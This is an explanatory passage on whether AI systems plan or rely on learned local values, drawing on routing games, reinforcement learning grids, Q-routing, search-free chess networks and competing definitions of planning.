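When many users share a network, its shape alone doesn't determine its efficiency. *Path selection and foraging efficiency in Argentine ant transport* (2009) concluded from simulations of ant trails that any measure of efficiency has to include the users' behaviour. In road traffic, for example, local feedback can lead away from the optimum even when there is no trap.

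Suppose one unit of traffic has to travel between two towns. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, so it takes a full hour only when everyone uses it. This example is named after Pigou, an economist who discussed the problem in 1920. If each driver takes the faster road, they all end up on the narrow one, and the average journey takes 1 hour. *Resource Augmentation* (Roughgarden, 2020) shows that the best division is half and half, which gives an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour. The efficiency ratio of selfish choice is therefore 4/3. Game theorists call this ratio the *price of anarchy*, and *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces it to a proposal by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999.

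When a share x of the traffic takes the narrow road, the average journey time is x² + (1 − x) hours. Its only minimum is at x = ½, so there is no other low point where traffic could get stuck. But traffic that starts at the minimum will not stay there, because a driver who leaves the wide road for the narrow one cuts her own journey from an hour to half an hour. She also slightly delays everyone already on the narrow road. Each further switch helps the driver who makes it but raises the average, from 0.75 hours at the minimum to 0.81 with three quarters of the traffic on the narrow road and 1 with all of it.

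The drivers do collectively minimize a quantity, but it is x²/2 + (1 − x), not the total travel time. This quantity is lowest when everyone is on the narrow road.

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic. If delays can rise more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit. When the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, everyone still ends up on it and the average is still 1 hour, but the best division of traffic averages 0.465 hours, so the ratio is 2.15. With x¹⁰ it is 3.5. For all delays that never fall as traffic rises, the paper proves a different guarantee, that the total travel time of selfish traffic is no greater than that of the best routing of twice as much traffic.

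Giving drivers another route can make their journeys longer. In the network used to illustrate Braess's paradox, each of two routes combines a road that takes one hour with a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. The two roads come in opposite orders on the two routes. Traffic divides equally, and every journey takes 1.5 hours. Then a connection that takes no time to cross is added, which lets drivers use both of the x-hour roads. At first this trip takes only an hour, so drivers switch to it. Once they have all switched, it takes two hours, although the best possible average is still 1.5. Nobody can gain by switching back, because the old routes now take two hours as well.

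Changing the signal can fix the problem without telling any driver where to go. An extra driver on the narrow road delays the others by x hours in total, so suppose a toll adds the equivalent of x hours to the trip. The road then appears to take 2x hours, the two roads look equal at x = ½, and selfish choice produces the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos state the general rule, which holds when the total delay on each road is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) considers the less favourable case in which the additions are real losses, such as deliberate delays. Even then, a good design brings the ratio down to 1 in Pigou's network and to about 1.19 in the worst case with two parallel roads. Like the value function of an agent in a grid, the adjusted cost is a local signal that somebody, or some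 earlier process, has fitted to the global problem.

The inefficiency of selfish choice depends on the network and the level of traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) calculates the ratio for a model of the Sioux Falls road network. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rises above 1 in moderate traffic, and returns towards 1 when traffic is very heavy. A test at a single level of traffic could therefore make the same drivers look either perfectly coordinated or wasteful, depending on the level chosen. The same paper also constructs a three-road network in which the ratio is above 1 at every level of traffic.

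### What improving steps can guarantee

Local feedback reliably reaches the optimum if its steps keep lowering the total being minimized and there is no local minimum, other than the global one, where they can get stuck. A convex total meets the second condition, because every local minimum of a convex function is also global. The shortest-path problem meets both conditions, within the limits on starting thickness and response found in the slime mould model. Soap films lower their total at every step but run into local minima. The total for Pigou's drivers is convex, but their steps raise it.

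Where these conditions fail, local feedback has no general guarantee, though it may still do well. Computer memory is an example where the feedback is local in time. A computer keeps a few pages of data in a small, fast memory and has to throw one out to make room for another. The ideal choice is the page whose next use lies furthest in the future, but the computer doesn't know the future. A common rule throws out the page that has gone unused for longest. If the fast memory holds three pages and a program cycles through four, this rule always throws out the page the program needs next, so every request fails, whereas perfect foresight would fail only once in three requests. With room for k pages, the rule can fail k times as often as perfect foresight in the worst case, which is a weak guarantee for a large memory. Yet as Roughgarden explains, the rule performs nearly as well as perfect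 foresight on most real programs, because they tend to reuse the pages they have used recently.

Some problems are also easy because an earlier process has removed the local optima where a search could get stuck. Proteins usually fold quickly into a low-energy shape, although finding that shape looks like a very hard search problem. Aaronson thinks evolution probably selected proteins without local optima, since a protein that folded unpredictably could harm the organism. An engineer who built a new protein to represent a hard puzzle would have no reason to expect it to fold so well.

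A ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a system uses more than local feedback, because the hexagon films that got stuck between very thin pins were only 4 to 6 per cent longer than the best tree. The evidence is much stronger if a system keeps finding the exact optimum on problems full of traps, from many starting points and with the options in different orders. Local feedback at the moment of acting is then an unlikely explanation. The system may be searching before it acts, or it may be using answers worked out during training.

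## Checking whether training has already done the planning

A rule that compares only the next possible steps can follow the best route from start to finish if training has given it an accurate value function. A short mathematical argument shows why.

### Why comparing next steps can be enough

Suppose an agent receives the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each further step. The total is then

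r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The expression in brackets is the total counted from the next state, so the total from any state is the next reward plus γ times the total from the state that follows.

Let V(s) be the largest total that an agent can get from state s. If it takes action a, it receives a reward r(s, a) and arrives in a new state s′, from which it can get at most V(s′). The best first action is therefore the one that makes the reward plus the discounted value as large as possible:

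V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. (If an action can lead to several states, the equation uses the average of their values, weighted by probability.)

If the agent knows V exactly and always takes the action with the largest sum, then V(s₀) = r₁ + γV(s₁). Applying the equation again to V(s₁) gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂). After n steps, the discounted rewards so far plus γⁿV(sₙ) still add up to V(s₀). If the rewards have an upper limit, the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the agent's total approaches V(s₀), the most any policy could get. The agent achieves this without comparing anything beyond the next states.

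### A wall between the start and the goal

In the grid below, an agent starts at A4 and has to reach E4. A wall fills column C except for one gap at the top and another at the bottom. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of a square is then 0.9^d, where d is the fewest steps needed to reach the goal from there.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
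| 1 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | wall | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.43 | wall | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.43 (start) | 0.48 | wall | 0.90 | 1 (goal) |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.53 | wall | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The first rule is to move only if the move reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. An agent following this rule goes from A4 to B4, three squares from the goal, and stops there because the wall is in front of it and a step up or down would increase the distance to 3.16. If it must move every turn, it does no better, because it steps away from B4 and then straight back.

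An agent that always steps to the neighbouring square with the highest value can also begin by going to B4. From there it moves down to B5 and B6, through the gap at C6, and up the other side to the goal. This takes eight steps, the minimum. The agent turns away from the goal at B4 only because 0.53 is higher than 0.43, though an observer might well think that it had foreseen the wall.

The discount is essential. If γ were 1, every square from which the agent could reach the goal would have a value of 1. The values would be correct, but the agent could wander forever among equally good squares.

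The stored values only have to rank the neighbours correctly. At the start, a good move leads to a value of 0.48 and a bad one to 0.39, so errors smaller than 0.045 cannot change the choice. Forty steps from the goal, the gap between those two values would be only 0.003. A network whose errors are about the same size everywhere could therefore choose reliably near the goal but erratically far from it.

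### How the values spread back from the goal

Training can find these values without anyone measuring the distances. Suppose the goal starts with a value of 1 and every other square with 0. In each sweep, the program replaces the value of every square except the goal with 0.9 times the highest value among its neighbours. After one sweep, the three squares next to the goal have a value of 0.9. After two sweeps, the squares two steps away have 0.81. The start gets its value on the eighth sweep, and A3, the most distant square, on the ninth.

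An agent that learns while it walks updates only the squares it passes through. On its first successful run, only the last square before the goal gains any value, because when the agent left each earlier square, all its neighbours still had a value of 0. If the agent kept taking the same eight-step route, the start would not gain value until the eighth run.

Each update uses one square and its neighbours, so it is local feedback, just as the flow in a single tube is. The updates never construct a route, but the agent takes the shortest one by following the finished values.

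An agent that chooses moves by state values has to know which square each move leads to. *Q-learning*, a standard form of model-free training, avoids this by storing a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, so the policy can pick the action with the highest value.

### Packets that find their own way

A communication network has to pass each packet of data from node to node until it reaches its destination. In *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, Boyan and Littman (1993) let every node learn its part of this task by a method they called Q-routing. For each destination and each neighbour, a node stores an estimate of how long delivery will take through that neighbour. It sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate.

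As soon as it has done so, the neighbour reports its own lowest estimate t for the rest of the trip. If the packet waited q units of time in the queue and took s units to cross the link, the sender adjusts its old estimate Q by

η(q + s + t − Q)

where η is the learning rate, usually 0.5 in the experiments. For example, suppose the old estimate was 10, the packet waited 2 units and crossed in 1, and the neighbour reported 5. The new evidence suggests 8, so the estimate falls to 9. Boyan and Littman describe the method as a version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, with nodes updating at different times and measuring delay rather than distance. No node has to know the layout of the network, and none stores a complete route.

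Q-routing was compared with fixed shortest-path routing in simulations of several networks, including an irregular 36-node grid. In light traffic, shortest-path routing was optimal, and Q-routing came close to it after an inefficient learning period. As traffic grew, shortest-path routing broke down because it ignored queues. Two nodes in the centre of the grid each lay on about 570 of the 1,260 routes and became congested. Q-routing learned to send some packets on a longer route across the top of the network, which kept delivery times low in considerably heavier traffic. Shortest-path routing was no longer optimal in heavy traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how close Q-routing came to the optimum there.

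Q-routing adapted quickly when traffic rose, but much more slowly when traffic fell again, and it never fully returned to the shortest paths. A node updates its estimate only for the neighbour it uses. If its estimate of the delay on a good route is too high, it avoids that route and never corrects the estimate after the queue clears. The ants that kept to the long branch of the bridge had a similar problem.

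Boyan and Littman tried a remedy in which each node polls all its neighbours for their estimates before every decision. In light traffic, this made Q-routing indistinguishable from shortest-path routing. In heavy traffic, it made the nodes switch back and forth between the central route and the upper one, and delivery was slower than with the basic method.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, gives names to the difference between a program that runs Dijkstra's algorithm on request and an agent that follows stored values. A *direct* optimiser works out an answer for the situation in front of it. An *amortised* optimiser learns a function from situations to answers beforehand, which spreads the cost of finding the answers over all the later occasions when it uses them. In symbols, if R(s, a) measures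 how good action a is in situation s, then

direct: a = the action that maximises R(s, a), computed afresh for each s

amortised: a = f(s), where training has already fitted f to many situations

A direct optimiser with unlimited time finds the best action. Extra computation instead makes an amortised optimiser fit its training data more closely, so if the data contain mediocre answers, it gets better at imitating them.

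The essay counts Q-learning and other model-free methods as amortised. It suggests that amortised systems are probably safer, because their behaviour should stay close to what training covered, whereas a direct optimiser with enough computation can behave in ways quite unlike anything it has done before. This argument is convincing for a table of values but less so for a large neural network, which, as the essay acknowledges, might learn to do direct search internally.

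Even an agent that compares the values of neighbouring squares does one step of direct optimisation, using values it learned through amortised optimisation in training. Most strong game-playing programs combine direct and amortised optimisation on a much larger scale.

### Chess and Go without a search program

Board games are good for measuring how far training can replace search, because researchers can test the same network with and without a search program.

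DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, has a network that takes a Go position and outputs a set of recommended moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how the program uses these outputs to search for a move. For each move, it adds the average value found so far to a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network recommends and smaller for moves that the search has already tried often. It follows the moves with the highest sums until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, runs the network on that position, then returns to the current position and repeats the process. Training then adjusts the network so that its recommendations match the moves the search favored. The network gradually absorbs the results of the search, which improves later searches.

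Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives ratings for a later program, KataGo, on a scale for professional players. One KataGo network had an estimated rating of 2,738 when it evaluated only the current position. A different network reached 3,863, around the level of the top human players, with a search of 32,768 steps per move.

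In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to put as much of a chess program's search as possible into a network. They took the positions from 10 million games played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, assess each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This gave 15.3 billion assessments, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these assessments. To play, the network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance. In this case, training had done the planning in advance, because a planner had produced every assessment the network learned from.

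Ruoss and colleagues tested the network on 10,000 puzzles, and it solved 95.4 per cent. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in the training data, so the network was not just recalling positions. They also held a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess.

| Network | Takes the move the network recommends | Compares positions one move ahead | Searches with 400 simulations |
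|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | – | 2,299 | – |

Search added at least 440 rating points to each of the two networks tested with and without it. But Leela's network, looking only one move ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero using its full search. So a better network can make up for much less search, and a high rating does not by itself show that a program searches.

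The largest network reached a higher rating, 2,895, against human players in fast games on Lichess. This is the best-known figure from the work, and Ruoss and colleagues called it grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that the evidence doesn't justify this label, because online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play and nobody has tested such a network in long games.

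The network also had help from Stockfish, a search program, in finishing games that it had almost won. Stockfish gave every forced win a value of 100 per cent, however long it would take, so the network had the same problem as an agent in a grid with no discount. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five, and nothing ensured that it would follow the same line on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues therefore played Stockfish's choice among the five best moves whenever all five scored above 99 per cent.

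Later networks play better without search than earlier ones did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on games that Leela played against itself using search. On a rating scale that fixes the network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2,299, the newer network reached 2,374 by playing the move it recommended and 2,466 by comparing positions one move ahead. Playing the recommended move took less than a fiftieth of the computation that the older network used per move.

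Miłosz and colleagues measured how often this network finds a forced checkmate without search. Its success rate was 99.9 per cent when mate was one move away, then 98.8, 92.6, 77.2 and 58.0 per cent for mates in two, three, four and five. Longer puzzles offer more chances for a mistake, but the network also chooses the first move less reliably when the mate is further away. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the right first move about 75 per cent of the time in a mate in five (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 99 per cent for a mate in two.

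More training can recover some of this. Miłosz and colleagues had the network play against itself without search, and updated its value for each position using its value for the position one move later, much as values spread through the grid. Its success rate on mates in four rose from 77 to 81 per cent. A version trained only on puzzles improved even more on puzzles in general but lost about 260 rating points in games, so testing a network on one kind of problem can be misleading about how much it has learned.

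Search is still valuable. The system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has a rating of 1,658 when its network picks moves without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains diminish, though, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

None of these results shows that the networks play without looking ahead. Removing the search program leaves all of the network's own computation in place, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs that one of Leela's networks looks ahead internally.

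### Where stored answers fail

Suppose somebody blocks C6, the gap the agent in the grid uses. The best route now runs through the top gap and takes ten steps. If the values stay fixed, the agent still heads for B6, whose value of 0.59 dates from when the gap was open. From there it steps to A6 or B5, each worth 0.53, then back to B6, and it never reaches the goal.

If learning continues, the values recover, but slowly. The first sweep after the change lowers B6 only from 0.59 to 0.48, because its neighbours still have values of 0.53. Those values were computed from B6's old value, and they now keep B6's new value too high. An agent at the start reliably sets off in the right direction only after five sweeps, and every value is correct after six.

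In Boyan and Littman's simulations, the nodes recovered quickly when a link failed because they never stopped learning. A neural network with fixed weights can't recover this way, but if it receives the grid's layout as input, it could learn the right values for many layouts in advance. Just twenty squares that can each be open or blocked give about a million layouts, so the network has to rely on regularities that many layouts share.

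Some problems have no regularities to rely on. One example is a game from an online debate about whether learned rules of thumb can replace search. The game uses SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text changes the output unpredictably. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string and takes ten turns. Each turn, the player adds A or B to the end, and SHA-256 turns the extended string into a new one. The player wins if the first binary digit of the final string is 1.

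A computer can easily win by searching. There are 1,024 possible endings, about half of which win, and computing them all takes 2,046 applications of the function. A player who chooses at random wins half the time, but trying both options on the last turn raises this to 75 per cent, searching the last two turns to 94 per cent, and the last three to 99.6 per cent.

Stored heuristics don't seem to help here, because strings that look almost the same have unrelated outcomes. Training also can't store the right move for every position, because the starting strings are random. It could if every game began with the same string, since there would be only 1,023 positions in which to choose. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 has no exploitable pattern. A network might also conceivably learn to compute the function and try out the endings internally, but it would then be searching.

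The main objection in the debate was that realistic tasks are unlike the hash game, and that rules of thumb might be enough for any of them. Most practical tasks do contain regularities, and the chess results show how well a system can play by learning them in training. So before taking strong performance as evidence of search, an evaluator should ask whether the task has patterns that the system could have learned in training. The hash game apparently has no such patterns, so a system that kept winning from random starting strings would almost certainly be searching.

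## Deciding what will count as a plan

The provisional definition of a plan, an internal state that represents later steps or outcomes and helps select the present action, is too loose. In the grid with the wall, the agent moves from B4 to B5 because of a stored value of 0.53, which represents a later outcome. The agent therefore has a plan under this definition, although nothing in the agent represents a route. Researchers have tightened the definition in several ways, and some systems count as planners under one version but not another.

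### Search through a model

In classical AI, a planning problem consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, and a rule f that gives the state each action leads to. A plan, as *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) sets out, is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₘ that leads from the start to a goal:

s₁ = f(a₁, s₀), s₂ = f(a₂, s₁), and so on, until sₘ is a goal state

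In the grid, "right, down, down, right, right, up, up, right" is a plan for getting from A4 to E4.

Planning is the search for such a sequence. The simplest methods go through the states one by one. In larger problems this takes too long, so programs use heuristics, such as the distance estimate in A\*, to try the most promising states first. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov as the landmark success of this approach.

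This definition separates having a plan from planning. An agent that receives the eight moves from somebody else has a plan but does no planning, and it will fail as soon as the goal moves. A judge usually wants to know whether the agent plans. In reinforcement learning, the usual definition requires a system to consult an explicit world model while it decides, as MuZero does. This rules out every network trained with model-free methods, whatever it has learned.

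### A profile of behaviour

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), which introduced the DRC design, Guez, Mirza and colleagues object to definitions of planning that depend on a system's inner workings. They ask whether a definition should rule out a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's assessments comes fairly close to this case. They prefer a "behaviourist approach" that looks for three properties. A planner should cope with a huge variety of new situations, because it can work out answers that a simple learned function would struggle to predict. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of chess, for example, are easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also do better when it has more time to think.

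Anybody can test for these properties without access to a system's internals, but all three come in degrees. Guez and colleagues trained several networks to find their way through 32-by-32 grids, with the obstacles, start and goal placed at random each time. A DRC network solved 30 per cent of the grids after a million steps of training and 99 per cent after ten million. A network with a planning algorithm built into its structure went from 80 to 97 per cent, and an ordinary convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, went from 3 to 90 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on how long the networks have trained, and it is hard to say how well one would have to do to count as planning.

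### A state that represents what comes next

Bush and colleagues define planning by what happens inside the system. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by these plans when it acts. The agent can predict consequences in any way, so it does not need an explicit world model. They exclude "background planning", in which a system uses a model during training to improve its policy.

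Without the requirement to form plans, simpler agents could count as planners. The same paper's abstract more briefly describes plans that predict the long-term effects of actions and influence the agent's choice. The 0.53 at B5 arguably does both. It fails the full test only because the agent at B4 forms no sequence of future actions. Bush and colleagues also cite a neuroscience definition from Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in which planning means selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". Read literally, this includes any agent that compares the values of neighbouring squares.

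Language models need their own definition of planning because their actions are tokens (words or parts of words), which they produce one at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning that the model does not write out. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a word or concept beyond the next token that causes it to produce that later word. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to cause the model to produce a context that the later word fits into. For example, when a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" should make it write "an" instead of "a".

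They demand so much because future words can be predictable without any planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from its activations. In another of their examples, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the representation probably plays no part in producing "is", which would follow whatever the capital was.

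*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses "improvisation" for a representation of a future word that has an effect only immediately before the word appears. It also excludes cases where the word is already in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there.

Backward planning can be detected in behaviour only where different end states require different early actions. A car on a motorway with no exits for ten kilometres makes the same moves whatever its destination, so even a navigation program would appear not to plan there.

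### Plans as commitments and as resources

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats plans as commitments. Somebody who decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday doesn't reopen the question every morning. The decision rules out dinner at home on Friday and raises further questions, such as how to get to the airport. Such plans are partial, and people fill in the details later. They are useful because people don't have the time or attention to work everything out afresh at each moment. The agent that follows stored values makes no such commitments, since it chooses again at every square and carries nothing over from its last choice.

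The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans do not control what people do. A canoeist may study a set of rapids and decide on a route between the rocks, but once in the water she responds to the current. Her plan helps by putting her in a good position to use her skills. Philip Agre and David Chapman made a related argument within AI in *What Are Plans For?* (1990). They distinguished plans as programs, which an agent executes, from plans as resources, which an agent interprets as it goes, much as a visitor interprets a friend's directions. Their program Pengi played a video game by responding to the situation on the screen without building plans.

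A trained policy that departs from the plan researchers found inside it may still have been using that plan as a guide. Finding a plan also does not show that the plan determines every action.

### Goals and efficiency without a plan

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that we can legitimately attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. One of his examples is a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. An opponent can usefully think of the program as wanting to do this, though that aim appears nowhere in its code. We can attribute a goal in this way without knowing how the system reaches it, so the attribution cannot settle whether the system plans.

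Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, go further and propose to measure biological intelligence by the efficiency of search:

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each further unit means it is ten times as efficient. One example is *Dictyostelium*, the amoeba from the chemical attractant experiments, travelling ten times its own length to food. Random wandering would take around 17,500 seconds, while the real cell takes about 100, so K is about 2.2. A flatworm that regrows its head after exposure to barium chloride has a K of about 21. The chemical destroys the original head, and within 37 days the worm grows a new one that tolerates it.

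The grid shows why K cannot identify planning. A random walker that starts at A4 and always moves to an open neighbouring square needs 98 steps on average to reach E4. The shortest route takes eight, so K is log₁₀(98/8), or 1.09. An agent that follows stored values and a program that searches a map both take eight steps, so they get the same score, though their scores would differ if K included computation. K also depends on how the random walker moves. If it loses turns by bumping into walls and edges, it needs 142 steps on average and K rises to 1.25, even though both systems still take eight steps.

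Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its baseline, and insist that the random walk obey the same constraints as the system. Many baselines would still meet that requirement. For the flatworm, they assume that tolerance requires changes in ten of 2,700 genes, and compare the worm with a blind search through all 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways of choosing ten. If a million of those combinations worked equally well, K would fall from 21 to about 15.

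Their framework treats look-ahead as a separate quantity, which they estimate at about one step for the amoeba. So the amoeba can be far more efficient than chance while barely looking ahead. For the flatworm they get about 22,000 steps by dividing a six-hour phase of cell division into one-second steps. They describe such estimates as educated guesses, but the more serious problem is that the length of the phase shows how slow the process is. It isn't evidence that anything in the worm represents 22,000 later steps.

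### Four cases

The table applies these criteria to the slime mould in its maze, the agent that follows stored values, the DRC network that plays Sokoban, and a navigation program that runs Dijkstra's algorithm.

| Criterion | Slime mould | Stored values | Sokoban network | Navigation program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches a world model | No | Disputed: one step at most | Disputed | Yes |
| Generalises, learns from little data, gains from time to think | Disputed: leans no | No | Yes | Disputed: leans yes |
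| Forms and evaluates plans that influence its actions | Disputed: leans no | Disputed: leans no | Yes | Yes |
| Represents a specific later step that shapes the steps before it | No | No | Disputed: leans yes | Disputed: leans yes |
| Commits itself to a plan (Bratman) | No | No | Disputed: partly | Disputed: partly |
| Uses a plan as a resource (Suchman, Agre and Chapman) | No | No | Unclear | Yes, with its driver |
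| A goal predicts its behaviour (Dennett) | Mostly | Yes, until the layout changes | Yes | Yes |
| Searches more efficiently than chance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To compare neighbouring squares, the agent with stored values consults a small world model, one step deep. With Q-learning it doesn't need even that.

The Sokoban network is harder to classify as a searcher. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that its weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. The network is not a searcher if search requires an explicit model, but it can reasonably be called one if the definition depends on what the network computes.

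Read literally, the behavioural profile fits the slime mould surprisingly well. The slime mould copes with new mazes, needs no training, and improves its route if it has more time. But it spends that time changing the tubes through which its fluid is already flowing, whereas Guez and colleagues gave their agent extra time before its first move. The navigation program can handle any map, but more time doesn't help it once it has found the shortest route. It still clearly plans, so the test should be whether performance rises with time until the system has the best answer.

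The stored values fail the criterion of Bush and colleagues because the agent forms no sequence of actions. In the slime mould, a thick tube directs the fluid but does not predict where it will flow. It is part of the route rather than a representation of it, and the cell detects the effects of the tube's thickness only when fluid flows through it.

The criterion for language models has to be adapted for the other systems. In Sokoban, a representation of a later push would have to change the moves that bring the player to the correct side of the box. The network probably meets this condition, though its designers didn't have this test in mind. For the navigation program, the destination should not count as evidence of a plan, because the driver typed it in, just as a word in the prompt doesn't count for a language model. A bridge in the middle of the route is better evidence, because the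 driver never mentioned it, and if she asks for a different bridge, the program changes the turns before it.

The verdicts on commitment are "partly" because the answer depends on how much of Bratman's account one requires. The Sokoban network can hold a route for one box while it pushes another, and the navigation program keeps its route until the car leaves it. Neither is known to treat a decision as a reason against reopening the question, which is central to Bratman's account. The driver clearly uses the program's route as a resource, since she still has to steer, brake and deal with a van parked in the road. It is hard to say what it would mean for the Sokoban network to "interpret" its own activations.

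### Too broad and too narrow

A broad criterion may count any process that ends in a good solution as planning. That would include soap films and a computer that solves a set of linear equations by elimination, even though elimination tries no candidate solutions. Restricting the term to general methods, which accept any problem from a wide class, only partly helps, because elimination works on any solvable set of linear equations, and a precomputed table of first moves covers every pair of junctions on its map.

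A better reply is to require that a plan be a state that represents particular later steps before they happen. This excludes the soap film, which represents nothing, and the table of first moves, which holds only the next road. It also excludes the value function, because a value of 0.53 represents how good the future is but not which steps lead there. Some cases will still be borderline, since a network's activations may carry only vague information about later steps.

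The opposite worry is that a narrow criterion may exclude a network that computes a route without listing the alternatives, as the Sokoban network appears to do. Taufeeque and colleagues describe how it starts fragments of routes at the boxes and the targets, extends them a few squares at a time, and cuts back those that run into obstacles. When fragments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. A short route usually beats a long one because it connects first, and the network does not seem to measure the length of either.

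But a criterion that required a list of complete routes would also exclude Dijkstra's algorithm. An empty seven-by-seven grid has 924 shortest routes between opposite corners, and the algorithm finds one of them after processing at most 49 squares. It compares partial routes at each square, without ever writing out two complete routes side by side. If this counts as comparing alternatives, then competition between fragments of routes probably should too.

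The reply makes the Sokoban network look a lot like the slime mould. In both, routes compete through local interactions and the shorter one tends to win, though no part of either system measures a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues even note that the network's activations resemble a value function. But the slime mould's competing routes are physical tubes, while the network's are numbers that represent pushes the player has not yet made. The network can therefore settle on a route before it touches a box, and researchers can read and alter the route at that stage. This difference justifies calling the network a planner but not the slime mould.

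Someone who thinks planning means comparing known route lengths can still deny that the network plans. The distinction matters because the two views predict different mistakes. A system that compares lengths should always take the shorter route, but one that takes whichever route connects first might be tricked into taking the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this weakness to make the network take the longer route.

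### Stating the criterion first

A researcher who chooses the criterion for a plan after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion, because there are so many criteria to choose from. It is better to write down the criterion before testing, along with the results that would count as evidence against a plan.

The right definition of a plan depends on why someone is asking. An overseer who hopes to read a plan in time to stop it needs to know that the system represents later steps and that this representation influences its actions. A transport company that wants to know how a system will cope with a closed bridge should care more about its behavioural profile and hardly at all about its internals. For the general question of whether a trained policy plans, the three conditions of Bush and colleagues are the best default, provided that researchers use all three. The conditions can apply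 to a policy that was not given a model, they exclude stored values, and researchers can look for evidence of each one separately. For language models on tasks where the ending affects the beginning, Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions are more suitable.

A yes-or-no answer also omits differences of degree, so the judge should report the extent of four properties: how many later steps the system represents and how accurately, how many alternatives it compares, whether it revises its choice before acting, and how much a change to the representation changes the action. The agent with stored values represents no later steps, compares at most four neighbouring squares, and revises nothing unless learning continues. The navigation program represents every turn, compares routes at each junction it examines, and finds a detour as soon as somebody corrects its map, although the driver can ignore its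 advice.

Trained policies are likely to fall somewhere between these two. Suppose that a system represents its next three moves accurately and the ten after that badly, compares two routes, and never revises its choice. If we say without qualification that it has a plan, readers may expect it to find a way round a new obstacle, which it can't do. But an overseer who is told that it has no plan may not realise that its next three moves can be read from its representations.

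## Testing behaviour, and how the tests mislead

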